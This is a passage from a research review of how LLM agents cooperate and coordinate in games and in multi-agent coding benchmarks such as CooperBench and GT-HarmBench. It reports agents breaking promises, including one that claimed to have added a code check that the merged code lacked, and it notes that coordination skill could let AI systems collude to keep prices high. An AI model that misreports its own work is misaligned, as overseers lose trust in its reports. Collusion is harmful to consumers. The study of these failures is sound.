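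o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini may have had too much to do. When requests were automated, they often left tasks unsubmitted even though they held all four pieces. o3-mini's submission rate fell to 61 percent, from 95 percent in the baseline. When replies were automated, all three models submitted nearly everything. A competitive motive can't explain the unsubmitted tasks, because an agent that wanted to outdo its colleagues would still submit its own finished work. Sending a message costs no money, but for each reply the agent has to find the right request and write out the piece and its value in a strict format. Even under the best plan, an agent sends about eight messages per turn.

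(The submission rates are themselves hard to interpret. At most 20 tasks can be waiting at any time, but o3's baseline figures imply about 43 unsubmitted ones per run, so the count may include a waiting task more than once.)

The prompt may also have encouraged rivalry. Every agent sees a board listing each colleague's revenue, along with a warning that agents can send altered values. Each agent keeps its own revenue, so only the instructions make the agents a team, and a model that has learned how companies and markets work might reasonably treat the board as a competitive ranking.

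Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. One added an explicit protocol to the prompt: request what you need, send what others request, and submit at once. Another paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The third hid the revenue board, along with public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The average numbers of completed tasks were:

| Model | Baseline | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden board |
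|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

If the diagnosis were right, the bonus should help the unwilling models most, and the protocol should help the incompetent ones most. Only o3 clearly fits this pattern. GPT-5-mini, supposedly unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was very bad at asking, gained little from a protocol that told it to ask. Even o3's gain from the bonus is ambiguous. The bonus paid nothing for submitting, yet o3's submission rate rose from 45 to 77 percent, while its reply rate rose only from 60 to 69 percent. The third remedy changed three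 things at once, so it doesn't show what hiding the scores alone would do.

A cleaner test would credit every agent with the group's total revenue and change nothing else. If o3 still haggled, the cause would more likely be a learned habit than the separate accounts. By contrast, *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which the helper must give something up to acquire information for a partner. It measures separately whether agents acquire the information, pass it on and use it.

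Yadav and colleagues compare two different measures when they report that efficiency collapsed after the number of agents doubled from 10 to 20. Their 10-agent figures are submission rates, whereas their 20-agent figures are completed tasks divided by 400. They report that o3-mini fell from 95 to 47 percent, but on the 20-agent measure it fell only from 51 to 47 percent. DeepSeek-R1 did fall sharply on that measure, from 42 to 20 percent.

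All eight models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Researchers have tested newer models on practical teamwork, mostly in programming.

### Coding agents that have to merge their work

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gives pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent adds one feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same parts of the code. The agents work on separate copies and can't see each other's files, but they can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests.

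GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks as pairs, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features alone. On 46 tasks with larger teams, the success rate fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Part of that decline may be due to larger teams having more features to get right. If each extra agent added a feature, and every feature had the same independent chance of working, the rates would have been 69, 57 and 47 percent.

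The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines successfully but failed the task because they never discussed the values their code should use.

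The researchers also read through 50 failures and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42 percent).** An agent heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist.
- **Commitment (32 percent).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One reported that it had added a check at particular lines, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- **Communication (26 percent).** Agents gave vague information or ignored questions. One asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

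None of these requires a selfish motive. An agent that breaks a promise here usually ruins its own result too.

Later tests suggest that the agents needed a way to share code more than a way to talk. ProKil (2026), in *docs*, a report in the benchmark's code repository, gives results for GPT-5.5 on 50 of the tasks. CooperBench (2026), the project's website, gives them for nearly the whole set:

| Arrangement | 50 tasks | Nearly all tasks |
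|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 26% | Not reported |
| One agent | 48% | 56% |
| Two agents sharing code through Git | 56% | 51% |
| A lead and a member with a shared folder and task list | 62% | 61% |

With messages only, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents did about half as well as one agent, much like pairs of GPT-5 agents. A newer model alone apparently didn't close the gap, although the two studies used different agent software. Adding Git, the standard tool for combining programmers' changes, closed most of the gap. In the last arrangement, the lead also combines both agents' work before submitting. Taking away the shared folder cut that team's successes from 31 to 15. Small differences in the first column mean little, because in another set of results for the same 50 tasks, one agent did slightly better than the pair with Git.

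Most of the remaining failures happened when the agents combined their work. In 72 percent of the failures with Git, and 87 percent of those with a lead, the final code was too broken for the tests to run. Nearly a third of the Git pairs submitted identical code, which CooperBench attributes to agents copying from each other until only one of the two features was left.

Identical submissions can also be a sign of good teamwork. ProKil describes two agents that each merged both features correctly but scored zero because the evaluation software couldn't apply the same changes twice. The pair passed once the developers fixed the fault. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, so the original success rates may be too low for both pairs and single agents.

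Relic is a system that turns repeated failures into team rules, which its software then enforces. For example, a rule may require a second agent to review any change to code that others depend on. On 47 of the tasks, a single agent succeeded 26 times and a pair using Relic succeeded 28 times, while pairs without Relic did worse than the single agent. On new projects, agents that had never worked together got 25 percent of the required behaviour right without the rules, 35 percent when they could read them, and 41 percent when software also enforced them. Enforcement helps particularly with broken commitments, because agents no longer have to rely on a partner's promise.

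Similar confusion occurs outside benchmarks. Du, Zhang and colleagues mention a report by the AI company Prime Intellect that GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code. It suspected that other agents working under it were interfering, and told its research advisers to read files without changing them.

### When a team beats one agent

A team can do worse than one agent even if its members coordinate perfectly, because some jobs don't divide well. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and nine models, for 260 combinations. They gave teams and single agents similar computing budgets, so each team member had less computing than a single agent.

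On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator scored 63 percent and single agents 35 percent. But teams whose members never communicated also beat the single agent, by 57 percent in relative terms, so most of the gain seems to have come from searching in parallel. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than single agents, which scored 57 percent. Teams without communication scored only 17 percent. In one example, a team assigned one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, though a single agent could do all of this in three quick steps. The problem was that the team divided the task, not that its members misread one another.

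Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. There are many exceptions, and their statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance. GPT-5.5's teams with a lead beat a single agent that already succeeded on 56 percent of the CooperBench tasks. In *DrugCoding* (2026), which tested newer models on programming for drug discovery, single agents averaged 96.8 percent and teams 97.4 percent. Teams did better with four of the seven models, most of all with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 92.2 to 98.4 percent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the 45 percent rule comes entirely from tasks in which agents work without a user, so it may not apply to work such as customer service.

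Teams also fail for reasons other than poor coordination. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier taxonomy with 14 kinds of failure, and Khatua and colleagues note that misalignment between agents is one major category in such analyses.

Another useful check is whether a team worked together at all. *OpenCollab* (2026) warns that agents may skip the handoffs their designers planned, in which case the score is a poor measure of the team's organisation. Its own comparison avoids this problem because software runs two coding agents on every task and chooses between their solutions. On one benchmark, 19 percent of the tasks were solved only by the pair and 9 percent only by the single agent, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear win would have been weak evidence of coordination, because both agents attempted the whole task and the pair needed only one good solution.

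## Which cooperative skill each kind of game tests

Agents can fail as a team because they don't want to help, because they misjudge their partners, or because the job is too hard for them. No game rules out all of these explanations, and different games leave different ones open:

| Kind of game | Skill it mainly tests | Usual confound | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
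| One-round dilemma | Restraint | An instruction to pursue one's own points | The agent will give up a gain, but perhaps can't predict a partner | Selfishness or obedience, but not poor coordination |
| Repeated dilemma | Reciprocity and choosing a shared strategy | Temptation, mistrust and disputes over shares look alike | The players reached a stable arrangement, perhaps only with familiar partners | Cooperation broke down, but not why |
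| Public goods game | Restraint in a group | With repetition or a threshold, doubts about the others | The agent will contribute, but perhaps can't divide up work | Free-riding, or a lack of trust if the game repeats |
| Stag hunt | Trust when trusting is risky | A liking for whichever option sounds cooperative | The players took the risk together | Caution, which may be sensible with that partner |
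| Battle of the Sexes | Settling which match to choose | Stubbornness looks like a wrong prediction | Someone gave way or the players took turns | A mismatch, but not whether anyone held out for more |
| Pure matching | Finding a focal point | Shared habits, such as choosing the first option | These partners find the same option natural | No shared way to choose, but not selfishness |
| Team game with hidden information | Sending and reading signals | Memory, counting and knowledge of published conventions | The team's code works, perhaps only within that team | Information got lost, but not where |
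| Shared workspace | Dividing work and adjusting to a partner | Planning, unfamiliar situations, or one agent doing everything | The work got done, but perhaps not by both | The agents are a poor pair, but not necessarily because conventions clashed |
| Task with free help | Noticing needs and answering requests | Heavy workload, strict formats and separate scores | Agents ask and reply, but might not if it cost them something | Help didn't arrive, but not whether anyone withheld it |

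A single inexpensive game would be enough to test cooperation if models that did well in it also did well in the others. Several studies have tested the same models on more than one kind of game, which provides some evidence on this.

### Where the coordination failure came from

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 136 different games with two players and two options. Each model played every model, including itself, in both roles, for a total of nine pairings and 1,224 games of ten rounds each. The version published in 2025 gives scores for five models, of which GPT-4 did best. All five models are now outdated, but people still cite the results.

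GPT-4 scored 0.99 in "win–win" games, where one outcome is best for both players. It scored 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family and 0.80 in "biased" games, which include Battle of the Sexes.

The win–win score is weak evidence of coordination. There are 36 win–win games if each player ranks the outcomes without ties. In 27 of them, at least one player has a dominant action, so the partner only has to respond to it. Only the other nine have a second, worse equilibrium where a pair could get stuck.

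The scoring also exaggerates the gap between families. Akata and colleagues divided each player's points by the most that player could have earned if both players had acted for its benefit. In a win–win game, both players can score 1. In their Battle of the Sexes, a match earns one player 10 points and the other 7, so a pair that always matches averages 0.85. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate score 0.8 each, because a player earns the most by defecting against a cooperator.

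GPT-4's much-cited coordination failure comes from Battle of the Sexes, a mixed-motive game. Its partner alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the pair matched in only five of ten rounds and GPT-4 scored 50 points. It would have scored 85 by following the partner's pattern, so selfishness alone is a poor explanation, though GPT-4 may have been trying to get the partner to choose GPT-4's favourite every round, which would have scored 100.

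GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves but didn't act on its predictions. When asked to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it coordinated better, including with people. The payoffs hadn't changed, so at least part of the original failure came from a lack of skill. But the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would have struggled with a pure coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

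### GT-HarmBench

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents six kinds of game as high-stakes decisions. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons without knowing what a rival state will do. A model advises each side separately, and the pair succeeds if the two pieces of advice produce the highest total payoff.

The first version of the study has 2,009 scenarios and an average success rate of 62 percent. The current version has 1,535 scenarios and a rate of 61 percent. Those totals are close, but the results for Coordination differ more:

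| Game | First version | Current version | Scenarios in current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 44% | 47% | 490 |
| Chicken | 80% | 77% | 379 |
| Stag hunt | 58% | 57% | 317 |
| Coordination | 87% | 80% | 180 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 48% | 47% | 141 |
| No Conflict | 100% | 100% | 28 |

In Chicken, each player wants the other to back down, and the worst result comes when neither does. In Coordination, the players only need to match, and the two options are equally good. In No Conflict, each player has a dominant action, and together these actions give both players their best result. Coordination and No Conflict, the games closest to pure common interest, make up only 208 of the 1,535 scenarios.

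The perfect score in No Conflict shows that the models could follow the stories and spot an option that was clearly best. The game is therefore a useful control, but it doesn't test coordination, because neither player has to predict the other.

The 80 percent in Coordination should be judged against a baseline of 50 percent, since two advisers tossing coins would match half the time. In one story, two hospitals choose between data standards called Alpha and Beta. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Alpha because it came first in the alphabet and in the text, and reasoned that the other hospital would do the same. This focal-point reasoning is sensible, but it depends on both sides seeing the same list. When the prompts included numerical payoffs, the models matched in about 85 percent of Coordination games. Shuffling the options lowered this by 10.5 percentage points, almost a third of their advantage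 over coin-tossing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the models that lost only 3 to 6 points.

In Battle of the Sexes, the models did slightly worse than coin-tossing, because copies of one model often chose their own side's favourite. The prompts contained no information about the partner, so Cobben and colleagues could pair answers from different models afterwards. These mixed pairs did 6 points better in Battle of the Sexes, but about 8 points worse in Coordination and 13 points worse in the prisoner's dilemma.

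### Whether one score predicts another

Willingness to cooperate and skill at matching seem largely unrelated in GT-HarmBench. In the current version, Grok 4.1 Fast's copies cooperated in 2 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas but matched in 88 percent of the Coordination scenarios. GPT-4o's copies cooperated in 79 percent and matched in only 66 percent. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.04.

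Stag hunt scores correlate with prisoner's dilemma scores (0.54) but hardly at all with Coordination scores (−0.11). This makes sense if a model tends to pick whichever option sounds cooperative. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both have such an option, but Coordination is a choice between Alpha and Beta, and neither name sounds cooperative.

Fifteen models are too few to tell whether dilemma and Coordination scores are related. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The measured correlation is currently 0.04, but it changes to −0.25 if one model, Qwen3 30B, is left out, and it was −0.51 in the first version's figures.

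Affonso's study of 38 games also found that cooperation scores varied more than coordination scores. Across 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent and coordination from 62 to 85 percent. This doesn't show whether models that score higher on one also score higher on the other, and the tests may have narrowed the range of coordination scores. Only one of the six "coordination" games, the focal-point game, is a game of pure common interest. The nine strongest models also played only against fixed strategies, once per strategy in each game. One of these strategies always chooses the same option, so a model can match it from the second round onwards by copying its last move.

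Affonso found that cooperative models made similar demands to other models in bargaining games. So even among mixed-motive games, a model that is generous in one kind may not be generous in another.

Dilemma scores from one study may not even predict dilemma scores from another. Seven models appear in both Affonso's study and the current version of GT-HarmBench:

| Model | Affonso: cooperation rate | GT-HarmBench: both copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma |
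|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 84% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

The correlation between the columns is about zero, though a sample of seven models is too small to rule out a strong relationship in either direction. Among other differences between the studies, Affonso's rate covers ten kinds of game, most of them repeated, with neutral labels and some opponents that always defect, while GT-HarmBench uses a single decision in a vivid story. When Cobben and colleagues gave the models only the payoffs, both copies defected in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas on average, compared with 32 percent when the models read the stories.

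The best evidence that a game score predicts anything beyond the game comes from Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They tested 41 open-weight models in six games, then had teams of agents built on the same models analyse data and write scientific reports.

The weakest-link game resembles a ten-player stag hunt. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. If everyone chooses 10, everyone earns 10. Raising one's effort above a level the others are certain to match is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all nine will raise theirs too. If their choices are independent, each must be about 93 percent likely to do so. People usually drift down to an effort of 3 or 4. The models came close to the best group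 result 64 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent in a commons game where taking the maximum is the dominant strategy.

Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game later wrote more accurate reports, even after Kumar and colleagues controlled for general ability and other factors. This is encouraging, but the models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and the controls may not capture every difference in ability across that range. Each team also used a single model, so the result doesn't extend to independent partners.

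None of these studies establishes that a model's score in social dilemmas predicts its skill at pure coordination, or the reverse.

### Objections to separate coordination tests

Most deployed agents can talk to each other, so a test without messages may pose a problem they will rarely face. In a pure matching game, one message is enough if the partner believes it. Talking is less reliable when interests conflict. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that communication consistently helped models in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to hurt them in Battle of the Sexes. In one GT-HarmBench condition, each model's prompt includes what the other side intends to do. In Chicken, models often took a promise to back down as a reason to go ahead, and the share of games in which neither backed down rose from 6 to 26 percent.

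Both of those games have mixed motives, so they aren't evidence that messages fail to help agents that want the same thing. CooperBench is better evidence, because its coding agents shared a goal and still gained little from messages. An evaluator can run a game with and without messages to measure how much a particular pair of agents gains from them.

Another objection is that a few companies will supply most agents, so partners may be similar enough to coordinate without trying. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. The researchers studied 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models, including each model with a copy of itself. In one game, a model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner guessed the word from the hint and the first letter. They also measured how similarly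 the two models represented the same texts internally. They estimate that the most similar pair would guess about 66 percent more words correctly than the least similar pair.

But models from one developer aren't always alike. By Potter and colleagues' main measure, the least similar pair was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Similarity can also hurt when one partner has to give way, as it did for the Waymo cars at the narrow passage. In GT-HarmBench's Battle of the Sexes, GPT-5.2's success rate was 22 points higher when it played with other models than with a copy of itself.

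Market pressure may solve coordination problems without researchers' help, because a company loses customers if its agents can't work together. But a company may profit from an agent that exploits others. If so, researchers should leave coordination to industry and concentrate on dilemmas. CoopEval's simulated selection is consistent with this argument, since it improved results in the stag hunt but removed cooperation from the unmodified dilemmas.

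The argument is persuasive for agents that one company deploys together, because the company sees the failures and bears the consequences. It is weaker for agents from rival companies. The companies would all benefit from a common convention, but each may want the others to adopt its own, which turns the problem into a Battle of the Sexes game. Customers also can't ask for the right fix if they mistake a coordination failure for a weak model.

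General progress in AI might also make special tests unnecessary. Chirra and colleagues found that the newest models write programs that coordinate with strangers much better than earlier models' programs did, so this is probably true of some skills. The argument is weaker for willingness to cooperate. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it reached the best total. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 to 57 percent over several generations of Google's Flash models. Kumar and colleagues found that larger models came closer to the best group result, but a tenfold increase in size moved them only about 0.06 closer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the choice of game mattered far more.

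Skill at coordinating without messages could also help AI systems collude, for example to keep prices high, so a high score isn't always desirable.

### A balanced test

A balanced test would keep the task the same and change one condition at a time. In the table below, a model plays Narrow Tunnel in four arrangements. The success rates are invented:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Likely reason for the loss at this step |
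|---|---|---|
| One model controls both agents | 95% | Planning mistakes |
| Two copies act separately and share one score | 85% | Trouble choosing different roles |
| Independently developed partners share one score | 60% | Different conventions or expectations |
| Independently developed partners each count only their own delay | 45% | Conflict of interest |

The identical-payoff controls show that the conflict of interest accounts for only 15 percentage points of the 55 percent failure rate in the last arrangement. Without those controls, an evaluator might blame selfishness for the whole rate. The 15-point figure isn't exact, because the conflict might have caused more or fewer failures if the partners had been copies.

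The independent partners should come from different developers and include some people, since models share much of their training text. In one-round games, each model can answer once in each role, and the evaluator can then pair the answers, as Cobben and colleagues did. Fifteen models give 105 mixed pairs this way, without a separate run for each pair. In longer games, partners respond to one another, so every pair has to play.

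Evaluators should score willingness and competence separately. To measure competence, they can ask a model to predict its partner's action before choosing its own. One score records whether the prediction was right, and another records whether the model's choice was the best reply to the predicted action. Asking for a prediction may itself improve play, as it did for GPT-4, so evaluators should leave the question out of some games.

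To measure willingness, the evaluator can vary how many points an agent loses by helping while keeping the workload the same. An agent that helps when it loses nothing but stops when it would lose a point is able but reluctant. If an agent doesn't help even when all players receive the same payoff, the evaluator should first check that the agent noticed the request and had time to answer.

Tests should also vary the story, the language, the order of the options and the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes no difference in theory, but it can change what models do. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares how six models' cooperation varied over ten payoff scales. For nine of the 15 pairs of models, the correlation was negative, so a scale that made one model more cooperative tended to make the other less so. Tests at different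 scales could therefore rank the models differently.

In focal-point games, two players may coordinate on an option because of its name or its position. The evaluator can first shuffle the options but keep their names, to see how much the players rely on position, and then replace the names too, to see how much they rely on meaning.

Finding out whether performance in one kind of game predicts performance in another would also take many models. With 15 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and with 41 the threshold falls to about 0.31. Models from the same family tend to behave alike, so a sample with several models from each family contains less information than its size suggests.
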